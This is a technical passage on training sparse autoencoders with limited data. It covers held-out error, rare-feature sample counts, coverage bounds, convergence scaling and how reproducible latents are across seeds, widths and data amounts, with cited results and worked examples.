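
*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a much longer run, with 100 passes over activations from an image model. The SAE had 8,192 latents and explained 99.78% of the variance on a separate test set, so it had not just memorised its training images. But a single figure from the end of training doesn't rule out a lower held-out error earlier in the run. The high score may also be largely due to a light sparsity penalty, which is the mean activation over all 8,192 latents multiplied by 0.01.

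O'Neill and colleagues trained for about 13,200 steps of 1,024 abstracts each, or roughly 50 passes over their astronomy data and 88 over their computer science data. With k = 16, widening the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 latents lowered the normalised error from 0.226 to 0.196 in astronomy and from 0.228 to 0.190 in computer science. They describe these figures as training metrics, so after that many passes, some of the improvement could come from memorising abstracts. Checking this would require comparing the same widths on held-out abstracts.

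The safe number of passes over the data is therefore unclear. It probably depends on width and sparsity as well as on the corpus, so measuring the held-out error in each run is better than borrowing a number from another paper.

### How often a rare feature appears

An SAE can have low held-out error and still contain many poorly learned latents. Suppose 10,000 latents each fire once per million tokens. Together they account for 0.01 activations per token. If L0 is 32, that is about 0.03% of all activations, too little to affect the total error noticeably.

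The number of examples of a feature is its firing rate times the number of distinct tokens:

| Firing rate | 5 million tokens | 50 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per 10,000 tokens | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Once per million | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Once per ten million | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |

Further passes don't add examples. A feature that fires once per million tokens still has only five after 100 passes over five million tokens.

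A simple model shows what having so few examples does to a latent. Suppose the feature adds a vector of length 1 to the activation, and the part that other latents leave unexplained is random, with a squared length of 4. Training settles on the average of the feature's m examples. In a space with many dimensions, the random parts are nearly perpendicular to the feature and to one another, so the average has length √(1 + 4/m). The latent's cosine similarity with the true direction is then

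1/√(1 + 4/m)

If the encoder and decoder directions match, this is also the latent's average reading on new examples. Its average reading on its own training examples is √(1 + 4/m).

| Examples | Average reading on training examples | Average reading on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.34 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 1.004 | 0.996 |

The correct reading is 1. With five examples, the latent's reading is too high on the tokens it trained on, because its direction includes some of their accidental content, and too low on new ones. The figure of 4 is an assumption, and a noisier remainder would need proportionally more examples.

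The number of independent examples may be even smaller, because a rare name or technical term often occurs several times in one document and nowhere else. Five firings can therefore come from a single text, and the latent may learn that document's subject or style along with the feature.

A low k can strengthen the tendency to fit accidental groups. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), which introduced the TopK rule, reports that training with k = 15 on MNIST images of handwritten digits assigned individual units to groups of images in the first few passes, much as a clustering algorithm would. Later passes reinforced those units while others got no gradient. The remedy was to start at k = 100 and lower it steadily to 15 over the first half of training, so that all the units could learn before the limit became strict. Similarly, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found that it is safer to start with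 too high an L0 and lower it.

### A minimum for giving every latent one example

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed for every latent to receive at least one. It assumes a fixed dictionary of N latents, one active latent per input and independent samples. Each input goes to the latent whose direction fits it best. For all N latents to receive a sample with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of samples must be at least

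(N − 1) ln(N(1 − δ)/δ)

With 16,384 latents and δ = 0.05, this is

16,383 × ln(16,384 × 19) ≈ 207,000

The logarithm arises because random samples keep landing on latents that already have a sample. After 16,384 samples spread uniformly at random, about 37% of the latents would still have none. After 207,000, the expected number of latents without a sample would be about 0.05.

That is close to the best case, because even spreading makes full coverage easiest. If a latent's share is only one input in a million, it takes three million samples to give that latent a 95% chance of even one example. But in an SAE with 32 active latents per token, each token provides an example for 32 latents. Dividing the figure for even spreading by 32 gives about 6,500 tokens, though the theorem doesn't cover this case. Neighbouring tokens in a text are also far from independent.

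The bound is therefore a minimum for coverage and is of little use for deciding how much data is enough. It assumes the directions are already learned, whereas in training a latent that received only one example would end up pointing at that one activation. The bound is more useful for showing the risk of increasing width, since ten times as many latents need nearly twelve times as many samples just to receive one each.

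### Tokens to convergence

Gao and colleagues measured how many tokens TopK SAEs with different numbers of latents (n) needed before reconstruction stopped improving. The number of tokens grew as about n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4. At those rates, ten times as many latents would need about 4.0 to 4.5 times as many tokens, and going from 4,096 to 16,384 latents would take about 2.3 to 2.5 times as many.

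If k stays fixed while the dictionary grows tenfold and the number of tokens grows fourfold, the average latent fires about 40% as many times during training. Gao and colleagues point out that tokens can't keep growing more slowly than latents indefinitely, because the number of tokens that train each latent would approach zero. The coverage bound implies the same, since it grows slightly faster than n. Their largest run was still far from that limit. For 16 million latents and one active latent per token, the bound is about 310 million tokens, less than 1% of the 40 billion they used.

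These exponents describe runs on a long stream of activations, where more tokens also mean more updates, so we can't tell from them how much of the growth comes from needing more distinct examples and how much from needing longer training. They also concern reconstruction, which can level off while rare latents are still changing.

Practitioners rarely train to full convergence. Gao and colleagues distinguish training to convergence from training for the lowest error at a fixed amount of compute, and suggest a token budget between the two. The best learning rate for convergence was about four times smaller than the best one for fixed compute. The largest learning rate at which training still converged fell as 1/√n, where n is the dictionary width, so quadrupling the width halves it. Comparing widths at a single learning rate can therefore make a wide dictionary look short of data when the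 learning rate is just badly tuned for it.

### Error and recovery as data accumulates

The clearest published curve of validation error against the amount of data comes from MacMillan and Ouellette's weather SAEs. The error levelled off only after at least 20 of the 40 years of data, or about 1.2 billion activations, which is a lot for dictionaries of at most 16,384 latents. However, 20 years is also about 146,000 training steps at their batch size of 8,192, and they note that a different learning rate might reduce the data needed. The activations also overlap heavily in content, because they come from only about 29,000 weather maps, spaced six hours apart, with 40,962 activations per map.

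Rare latents can lag behind for reasons unrelated to the number of examples. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, analyse a decoder whose latent activations are known and held fixed. For an isolated feature that is present on a fraction ρ of inputs, the average gradient is proportional to ρ. Under ordinary gradient descent, its error shrinks over training time t as

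error ∝ exp(−ηρt)

where η is the learning rate. A feature present on 0.05% of inputs therefore takes 800 times as long to learn as one present on 40%. Adam reduces the disparity, but in their simplified analysis a factor of at least the square root remains, which is about 28. Training can therefore be finished for common features and barely begun for rare ones. More passes can help with this.

BeFOND, an alternative method, rescales the decoder updates to remove their dependence on frequency. It also replaces the encoder with a repeated calculation for each input, in which overlapping latents compete to explain the activation. In a synthetic test, BeFOND reached an F1 of 0.28 on the rarest quarter of features after 1,000 updates. Two other versions, one using ordinary gradients for learning and the other for both learning and encoding, were still below that after 100,000 updates, even though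 each was tuned separately. The repeated calculation makes BeFOND slower, but a researcher with little data may accept using more compute on each activation.

Vafaii and colleagues also trained standard SAEs on 200 million samples from *SynthSAEBench*, this time with as many latents as features. They then changed the training recipes to keep more latents alive, and also adjusted the sparsity and learning-rate schedule. For JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, they periodically reset dead latents. For BatchTopK, they reserved a place in each batch for every latent's strongest positive activation. The table gives F1 on the rarest quarter of features, measured on a million held-out samples.

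| Design | F1, original recipe | F1, changed recipe | Dead latents, original | Dead latents, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.298 | 0.585 | 1,672 | 504 |
| JumpReLU | 0.187 | 0.729 | 8,092 | 367 |
| Matryoshka | 0.405 | 0.846 | 5,159 | 495 |

The original figures are averages over three seeds, while the changed ones come from one seed. BeFOND averaged 0.952 with almost no dead latents. Since the number of samples was the same throughout, most of the original shortfall came from training rather than a lack of examples. Even a feature with the benchmark's lowest specified frequency, 0.05%, would appear 100,000 times in 200 million samples, or less often if its parent feature is frequently absent. The test therefore provides little evidence about features that occur once per million tokens in a language model.

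Vafaii and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B to compare BeFOND with a public JumpReLU SAE from the Gemma Scope collection, each with 524,288 latents. They scored both on 113 classification tasks in which the classifier uses only one latent. BeFOND matched the public SAE's score after about six million training tokens, while the public SAE had trained on eight billion.

Six million tokens may still be too few for a dictionary of this size. A feature that fires once per million tokens would have had about six examples. The classification tasks cover a limited set of labelled concepts, most of them probably common. A Matryoshka SAE trained on 50 million tokens also equalled the public SAE, with an accuracy of 0.774, so doing well on these tasks seems to require little training data even with a standard design. Preprocessing differed too, since only the new SAEs used whitened activations.

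### A procedure for a small run

The held-out set should consist of whole documents. Tokens from one document share vocabulary and subject, and a language model's activation at each token carries information about earlier ones. Suppose all five examples of a rare feature come from one document. If 10% of tokens are held out at random, at least one example has a 41% chance of ending up in the held-out set. A latent trained on the other examples will probably fire on that token too and appear to generalise. Holding out whole documents keeps all five examples on the same side of the split. Duplicate documents should be removed first. For data ordered in time, such as weather, later years can serve as the held-out set.

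Li made the test tokens even less dependent on one another by taking only one position from each 2,048-token sequence in a validation file that the SAEs had not trained on. A few hundred such positions can be enough to estimate the average error, but counting rare latents takes far more. For a latent that fires once per million tokens, an expected count of 20 firings requires 20 million held-out tokens, four times the size of a five-million-token training set.

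During training, it helps to measure the error on a fixed sample of training documents and on the held-out set, using the same weights for both. The average training loss over the past epoch is a poor substitute for the error on the training sample, because it mixes results from older weights. If both errors are still falling, training should continue. If the held-out error has started to rise, the checkpoint where it was lowest should be kept. Choosing a checkpoint this way makes its held-out error look slightly too low, so the final figure should come from a third set of documents.

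Researchers should record the number of live latents on held-out data alongside the error, since a final report of no dead latents can be wrong. O'Neill and colleagues report none, but for their widest astronomy dictionary at k = 16, the average base-10 logarithm of the firing rates is −6.27. A latent that fired on just one of the 272,000 abstracts would have a value of −5.43. The reported average is lower than that, which is hard to explain unless some latents never fired.

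For latents that do fire, one can measure how much the squared error rises when a latent's contribution is removed:

‖x − x̂ + zᵢdᵢ‖² − ‖x − x̂‖²

The average should be similar on training and held-out tokens where the latent fires. Many rare latents will fire too rarely on held-out tokens for this comparison, but one can still count the training documents on which each one fires. A latent that depends on two or three documents should not support any claim about the subject model.

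It helps to train several widths, such as 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384, on the same documents with the same L0 and number of passes. The learning rate should be tuned for each width or scaled as 1/√n, where n is the width. If a wider dictionary lowers the training error but not the held-out error, the extra latents are fitting the sample. If it lowers both errors but adds few latents that fire across many documents, reconstruction has improved but few of the new latents can be interpreted with confidence.

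Repeating the run on half the documents, with the same number of steps and batch size, shows whether data is the bottleneck. If held-out error is clearly higher than in the full run, more documents would probably help. If the two errors are about equal, more text is unlikely to improve reconstruction much, though it may still improve the rare latents.

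## Testing whether a small run's features reappear

Training a second SAE and looking for the same latent in it is the most direct way to find out whether the latent depends on the training sample or the random initialization. If the second SAE is trained on far more data, the comparison also shows which of the small run's latents a large run would find.

### Pairing the latents of two dictionaries

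An SAE's latents have no fixed order, so latent 5 in one SAE normally doesn't correspond to latent 5 in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) pairs latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The algorithm is run once on the cosine similarities between decoder directions and once on those between encoder directions. A latent is a strict match if both pairings give it the same counterpart and both similarities are at least 0.7.

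Suppose a small run produced latents A1, A2 and A3, and a large run produced B1, B2 and B3. Each cell gives the decoder similarity, then the encoder similarity.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 / 0.40 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 / 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.30 |

Pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives a total decoder similarity of 1.70. Pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives 2.15, the highest of the six possible totals. This pairing also has the highest total encoder similarity, 1.65. The decoder and encoder therefore match each latent to the same counterpart, but only A1 is a strict match. A2's encoder similarity is too low, at 0.60, and A3's similarity is too low for both the encoder and the decoder.

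A faster rule compares only decoder directions and matches each latent to the nearest one, even if another latent already matches it. Here A1 and A2 would both match B1, giving two matches out of three instead of one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule and reports that requiring one-to-one pairs hardly changed which latents matched. Dropping the encoder requirement can change the matches more, so percentages from the two rules are not directly comparable.

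A similarity of 0.7 still allows an angle of 46 degrees between two directions, but it is far higher than chance would produce. In 768 dimensions, the nearest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.14. Lim, Dasari and colleagues checked this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) by randomly rotating one of two trained dictionaries, after which no latent reached 0.7.

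### Small runs against a 500-million-token run

Ghosh and colleagues applied the strict test to SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations, using SAEs trained on 500 million tokens as the reference. The activations came from Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 16,384 or 65,536 latents, but used only the larger width for Qwen.

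Most of the usual scores changed little with the amount of data. The table shows scores for a Gemma BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents and k = 80. The third column gives the accuracy of classifiers that use a single latent, and the last gives an automated rating of how well a written description predicts when a latent fires.

| Tokens | Loss recovered | One-latent accuracy | Interpretability score |
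|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 0.732 | 0.815 |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 0.787 | 0.833 |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 0.729 | 0.835 |
| 500 million | 0.987 | 0.765 | 0.821 |

The smallest run leaves 2.1% of the loss unrecovered and the reference leaves 1.3%. This gap of 0.8 percentage points means the smallest run does about 60% more damage to the model's predictions. At 25 million tokens, the damage is only about 15% more than the reference's. The other two scores don't improve steadily with more data, and absorption got worse in Gemma's ReLU SAEs.

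Strict matches behaved very differently. Ghosh and colleagues report the percentage of latents with a strict match in the reference for ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs:

| Subject model and SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
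| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |

For the Qwen BatchTopK SAE, that means about 750 of 65,536 latents at 5 million tokens and 12,000 at 50 million. Many other latents pointed in roughly the right direction. With the threshold lowered to 0.3, 34% of the latents matched at 5 million tokens and 73% at 50 million.

Two latents that roughly agree may not have the same meaning. In one Gemma pair with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the automated description of the small run's latent was medical words, especially about cancer, while its counterpart's was mathematical expressions, code and lists. In a pair above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs. These are single examples, but they show why an agreed counterpart is weak evidence of a shared meaning. In the Gemma BatchTopK SAE, 67% of latents already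 had an agreed counterpart at 5 million tokens, when only 2.2% were strict matches.

Under the conditions of the earlier convergence theorem, the encoder and decoder pairings also come to agree as the amount of data grows, if the best pairing is clearly better than every other. Ghosh and colleagues add that the pairings can agree long before the similarities are high, as in the three-latent example.

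One of the theorem's conditions is that only one dictionary is optimal, and more data or longer training cannot make that true. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a related definition, under which an SAE is identifiable if independent training runs on infinite data yield approximately the same dictionary and activations, apart from order and sign. If two long, well-trained runs still disagree, it would be unreasonable to expect a small run to match either completely.

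### Random or diverse activations

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether choosing activations more carefully could make up for having few of them. They compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. This covers more of the activation space but favours unusual activations. At 5 million tokens from Gemma, the activations selected by farthest-point sampling had an average norm 29% larger than that of the full stream, while a random sample had the same average norm.

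Training on diverse samples gave worse reconstruction than training on randomly selected ones. For the Gemma BatchTopK SAE with k = 80, loss recovered at 5 million tokens was 0.951 with diverse samples and 0.979 with random selection. Diverse samples also generally gave worse results on tests that remove one concept and check that others survive, but they gave higher interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons across models, SAE types and budgets.

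Some of that advantage may come from sparsity, since a lower L0 often makes latents easier to interpret. The BatchTopK SAE trained on diverse activations had an L0 of 51 on ordinary text instead of 80, probably because its threshold suited longer activations. Ghosh and colleagues report no strict matches for diverse samples. Without evidence that these samples help a small run find the same latents as a large one, random selection is the safer default.

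### Training steps, shared starts and L0

The small runs may have taken fewer training steps as well as using less data, so the match figures do not isolate the effect of less data on a dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues describe a fixed number of steps, but at the stated batch size of 2,048, using each activation once would take 2,441 steps for 5 million tokens and about 244,000 for 500 million.

The L0 values suggest that the small runs were not simply stopped early. The sparsity penalty rises over the first 5,000 steps, so a ReLU SAE stopped at step 2,441 would reach only about half the full penalty. Among the 500-million-token ReLU SAEs for Gemma with 16,384 latents, halving the coefficient from 0.06 to 0.03 raises L0 from 84 to 271. But the 5-million-token SAE with a coefficient of 0.06 has an L0 of 83, about the same as its reference. Either it took more steps or its penalty rose faster,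 so the effect of training length on the match figures remains unclear.

The small SAEs also seem to have started from the same random weights as the reference. Ghosh and colleagues describe three matched pairs of latents, and in two of them both latents have the same index (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). If the starting weights were independent, the chance of any one pair sharing an index would be at most 1 in 16,384. One of these two pairs has an average similarity below 0.2, so the algorithm may have matched its latents only because of remaining traces of the shared starting weights.

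Starting SAEs from the same initialization probably inflates the number of both agreed counterparts and strict matches. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem with an earlier study that matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. That study used the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which all started from the same seed.

The text was also more varied than a small corpus would provide. Each small run used a random 1%, 5% or 10% of 500 million activations, so its examples of a rare feature came from many documents. A researcher with only 5 million tokens of text would have about a hundredth as many documents as the full set, so the match rate could be even lower.

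The higher match rates of ReLU SAEs are hard to attribute to the activation function because sparsity also differed. On Gemma, the reference ReLU SAEs had L0 values from 84 to about 1,900, while BatchTopK stayed near 80 or 160, and there is only one match rate for each type. At a width of 16,384, the average latent fires on 7.9% of tokens at an L0 of 1,290, compared with 0.5% at an L0 of 80. That gives each latent about sixteen times as many examples on average, which could matter a great deal in a small run.

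### How often two long runs agree

Ghosh and colleagues did not compare two 500-million-token runs with each other, so we don't know how far the 29% match rate is below the achievable maximum. Studies of random seeds provide rough estimates of that maximum.

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only 42% of latents were strict matches between two seeds. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Most similarities were either high or low, which makes the 0.7 cutoff less arbitrary. Overlap rose with training time but fell as the dictionary grew wider or k increased. ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

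Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each latent comes back by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each on a billion tokens. For a latent in one SAE, its reappearance rate is

(number of other SAEs with a decoder direction at similarity 0.7 or more) / 95

They call a latent stable if the rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. The average rate was about 75%. They also compared several types of SAE with 16,384 latents:

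| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

TopK and BatchTopK were almost identical, while JumpReLU was more stable with nearly the same reconstruction. ReLU was the most stable but had the worst reconstruction. With TopK at k = 64, the share of unstable latents fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens, so more data alone did not make every latent reproducible.

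The closest match to Ghosh and colleagues' setting is a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Gerasimov and colleagues found 56% of its latents stable and 1.3% unstable, so two such runs share more than half their latents under the decoder-only rule, though the strict rule would give a lower figure. Against a ceiling like this, 29% at 50 million tokens is a larger share than it first appears, but 2.2% at 5 million tokens is still very low.

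Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M from three seeds and tracked how stable the latents were during training. They labelled a latent stable if it reappeared in both other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in neither, and left out latents that reappeared in only one or that rarely fired. At k = 64, 15% of labelled latents were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Of all latents, including those left out, 64% were stable at a billion tokens.

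At k = 256, only 3.4% of all latents were stable after a billion tokens. About 69% were dead, but even among the live ones only 16% were stable. Each token used half as many latents as the activations have dimensions (512), so sparsity does little to single out particular directions.

The early figure of 15% may be due as much to the number of training steps as to the amount of data. Splitting 50 million tokens into batches of 32,768 gives only about 1,530 steps. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used 5 million distinct tokens but trained for 20,000 steps of 4,096 activations, or about 16 passes over the data. Between 44% and 68% of live latents had a decoder match in another seed, depending on the subject model. Widths, learning rates and matching rules also differed between the two studies. Still, seeds can agree on a small dataset if training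 continues long enough.

That agreement is limited evidence, because both seeds saw the same 5 million tokens and could have learned the same quirks of that sample. The other seed studies kept the data order fixed, which probably raises agreement too, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge.

### What an unstable latent means

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up activation space, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Their main evidence is that latents without a match can still be interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it fired. Its counterpart in an SAE trained with another seed had a similarity of 0.10. Across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, an average of about 35% of each SAE's latents appeared in none of the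 others. Discarding every unmatched latent would therefore remove some that are easy to understand.

Gerasimov and colleagues regard the latents that disappear as less important. In their GPT-2 SAEs, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones. The descriptions of unstable latents more often concerned spelling: 39% contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents. To allow for the difference in frequency, they switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. This still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than switching off the stable latents.

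They argue that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same small region of activation space. For example, infinitely many pairs of directions can describe every point in a plane. In a synthetic test, they built 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed. The SAEs also found the plane but not the individual features in it, and the latents for those 20 features reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

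In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents captured other SAEs' unstable latents nearly as well as its own. This supports the idea of shared subspaces, but those subspaces are large. The unstable latents have an effective rank of about 500 in a 768-dimensional space, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. A space that large can hold very different sets of features. Gerasimov and colleagues present the synthetic test as evidence for one possible mechanism and don't claim that it explains every unstable latent.

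Lim and colleagues raise another objection: if shared subspaces explained matches as well as failures to match, a latent might pass the test because an unrelated direction lay nearby. They compared when matched latents fire and found a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the matches are genuine. This result is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' account, because the test covers latents that reappear and their account mainly concerns those that do not.

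The few latents a researcher most wants to study may be the least reproducible. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the subject model's loss rises when each is removed. Across five models, including GPT-2, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in a run with another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents.

They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions that can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. If an activation has length 10 along that direction, one latent pointing the same way can represent it with a value of 10. Two latents tilted 60 degrees from the direction, on opposite sides, can also represent it with values of 10 each, because each contributes 5 along the direction and their sideways parts cancel. TopK does not favor the single latent, so different seeds lead to different combinations. Removing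 one latent of such a pair leaves a large sideways error, which makes the latent look important.

This is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' result for stable latents as a group. The latents that split the dominant direction between them make up only about 1% of the dictionary, and across all latents Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility. The problem appears when someone studies only the top-ranked latents. Dropping the first token of each text reduced the dominant direction's share of variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

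Instability can also indicate that there was little structure to find. Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable features fell sharply. Automated interpretability scores could still be high, so readable descriptions alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Predicting stability from one run

Lim and colleagues tried to predict which latents would reappear without training other seeds. Their best single predictor is neighbour crowding:

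crowding of latent i = average of cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) over the ten nearest latents j

Predictions were measured by AUROC, the probability that a random stable latent gets a higher score than a random unstable one; random guessing gives 0.5. At k = 64 and a billion tokens, crowding alone scored 0.816 and firing frequency alone scored 0.610. A classifier that also used average activation, contribution to reconstruction, encoder length and encoder offset scored 0.869.

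They had instead expected runs to agree more on isolated directions, which every run would have to find, than in crowded regions, where runs could learn different directions. They suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that attract latents in every run. Isolated latents may also have moved less from their random starting directions, which would make them both far from their neighbours and hard to match across runs. That would fit the classifier's higher score of 0.937 at 50 million tokens, when many latents had probably learned little.

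The classifier transfers well between models of the same family but poorly between different amounts of training. One fitted at 50 million tokens scored only 0.697 at a billion. Fitting it also requires labels from several seeds. Since repeating a small run takes little compute, retraining is a better test than prediction. Crowding is most useful for checking a single SAE that someone else has trained.

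### Ways to raise stability

An L1 penalty on activations removes the ambiguity that massive activations create. In the example above, the single latent has a total activation of 10 and the pair has 20, so the single latent incurs half the penalty. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, and the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and reconstruction hardly changed. Removing the dominant direction from the activations before training and adding it back afterwards had a similar effect. In affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 reappeared, but the method did little to raise the share across the whole dictionary.

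Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalise the weights instead:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(sum of squared encoder weights + sum of squared decoder weights)

When every decoder column has length one, the decoder term is constant, so the penalty affects only the encoder. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the share of live latents with a strict match across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

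At k = 40, however, the penalty reduced the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699. If the percentages apply at that k, the number of shared latents rose from fewer than 330 to about 600, a much smaller gain than the one in the percentages. The unpenalised SAEs were also unusually unstable, with an average best similarity of at most 0.32, while Lim and colleagues report 0.79 for the same model and layer. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a dictionary of about 1,500 latents without the penalty would give similar results, but did not test this. For a small run, starting with a narrower dictionary is simpler.

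Another approach is to combine several seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the directions that reappeared most often. After about 2 million tokens of further training, it reconstructed nearly as well as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents, although some latents became less reproducible again during that training. This approach is practical when each run takes little compute.

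In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replace the encoder with a separate search for the best sparse activations of each input, and update the dictionary from the results. They tested the method on a million synthetic activations with known features. The TopK dictionary's average similarity to the true one was 0.98 with 3,072 features, but only 0.18 with 12,288. The new method was nearly perfect at both sizes, so the data was sufficient and the ordinary training method caused the failure. On real vision and language models, the new method's dictionaries were also 17.6% more consistent between seeds than the average of six SAE designs.

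Across these synthetic tests, methods with more agreement between seeds also came closer to the true features, with a correlation of 0.90 for dictionaries. But seeds can also agree on the wrong features. If L0 is too low, training rewards every seed for mixing correlated features, and the seeds may all learn the same mixtures. In Gerasimov and colleagues' results, lowering k from 64 to 32 made more latents stable, so choosing k by stability alone would favour the sparsity levels where mixing is most likely.

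### Running the test on limited data

Without a large reference run, a researcher can split the documents into two halves and train an SAE on each from different random starts. To help explain why some latents don't reappear, they can train two more SAEs, both on the same half but from different random starts. A latent that reappears on the same documents but not on the other half probably depends on the sample. If a latent doesn't reappear even on the same documents, it depends on the random start or training hasn't finished.

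Two small runs are harder to match than a small run and a large one, because both contain errors. In the simple model used earlier for rare features, a latent learned from m examples has a similarity of 1/√(1 + 4/m) with the true direction. Two latents learned from separate sets of m examples have a similarity of

1/(1 + 4/m)

With five examples, a latent would match a perfect reference at 0.75 but another small run's latent at only 0.56. A latent needs four examples to pass 0.7 against the perfect reference and ten in each half to pass it against another small run. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that a rare latent is spurious.

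The SAEs should have the same width, L0 and number of training steps, and the comparison should report live latents separately. If many matched latents have the same index in both runs, the runs probably started from the same random initialization by mistake. For the latents that matter most, it is also worth comparing activations on held-out documents, as Lim and colleagues did. A stricter version of their test required a correlation of at least 0.5 with the matched latent in both other seeds.

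## What changes with a wider dictionary or different data

If a researcher with little data trains a narrow pilot SAE and later a wider one, many of the pilot's latents may have no counterpart in the wider dictionary. This could happen even with unlimited data, because the directions that minimize loss at one width are not always a subset of those that minimize it at another.

### Why latents change with width

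One reason is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one. For example, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. There may then be no latent for punctuation in general.

Whether the broad latent still matches any of the narrow ones depends on how much they share. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, found a weekday latent in a GPT-2 SAE with 768 latents that split into latents for individual days in an SAE with 49,152. The weekday direction lay close to the average of the day directions. Suppose each of the seven day directions consists of a shared part and a part of its own, all perpendicular to one another, and each day's own part is r times as long as the shared part. The average then has a cosine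 similarity with each day of

√((1 + r²/7) / (1 + r²))

The similarity is 0.76 at r = 1 and 0.56 at r = 2. At r = 2, no day latent would pass a 0.7 threshold, even if both SAEs had learned their directions perfectly.

Latents can also combine. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow SAE can have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and represent a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A wider SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only one. The wider SAE is sparser but has learned nothing new. Under TopK, using the combined latent lets another latent be active. Under an L1 penalty, activating two perpendicular unit directions at strength 1 adds 2λ to the loss, while representing their sum with a single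 unit direction adds only 1.41λ.

A matching test can miss this change. The "blue square" latent's direction has a similarity of 1/√2, or 0.707, with "blue", so the latent just passes the 0.7 threshold although it fires only on blue squares. If the latent also included a texture, the similarity would fall to 0.58.

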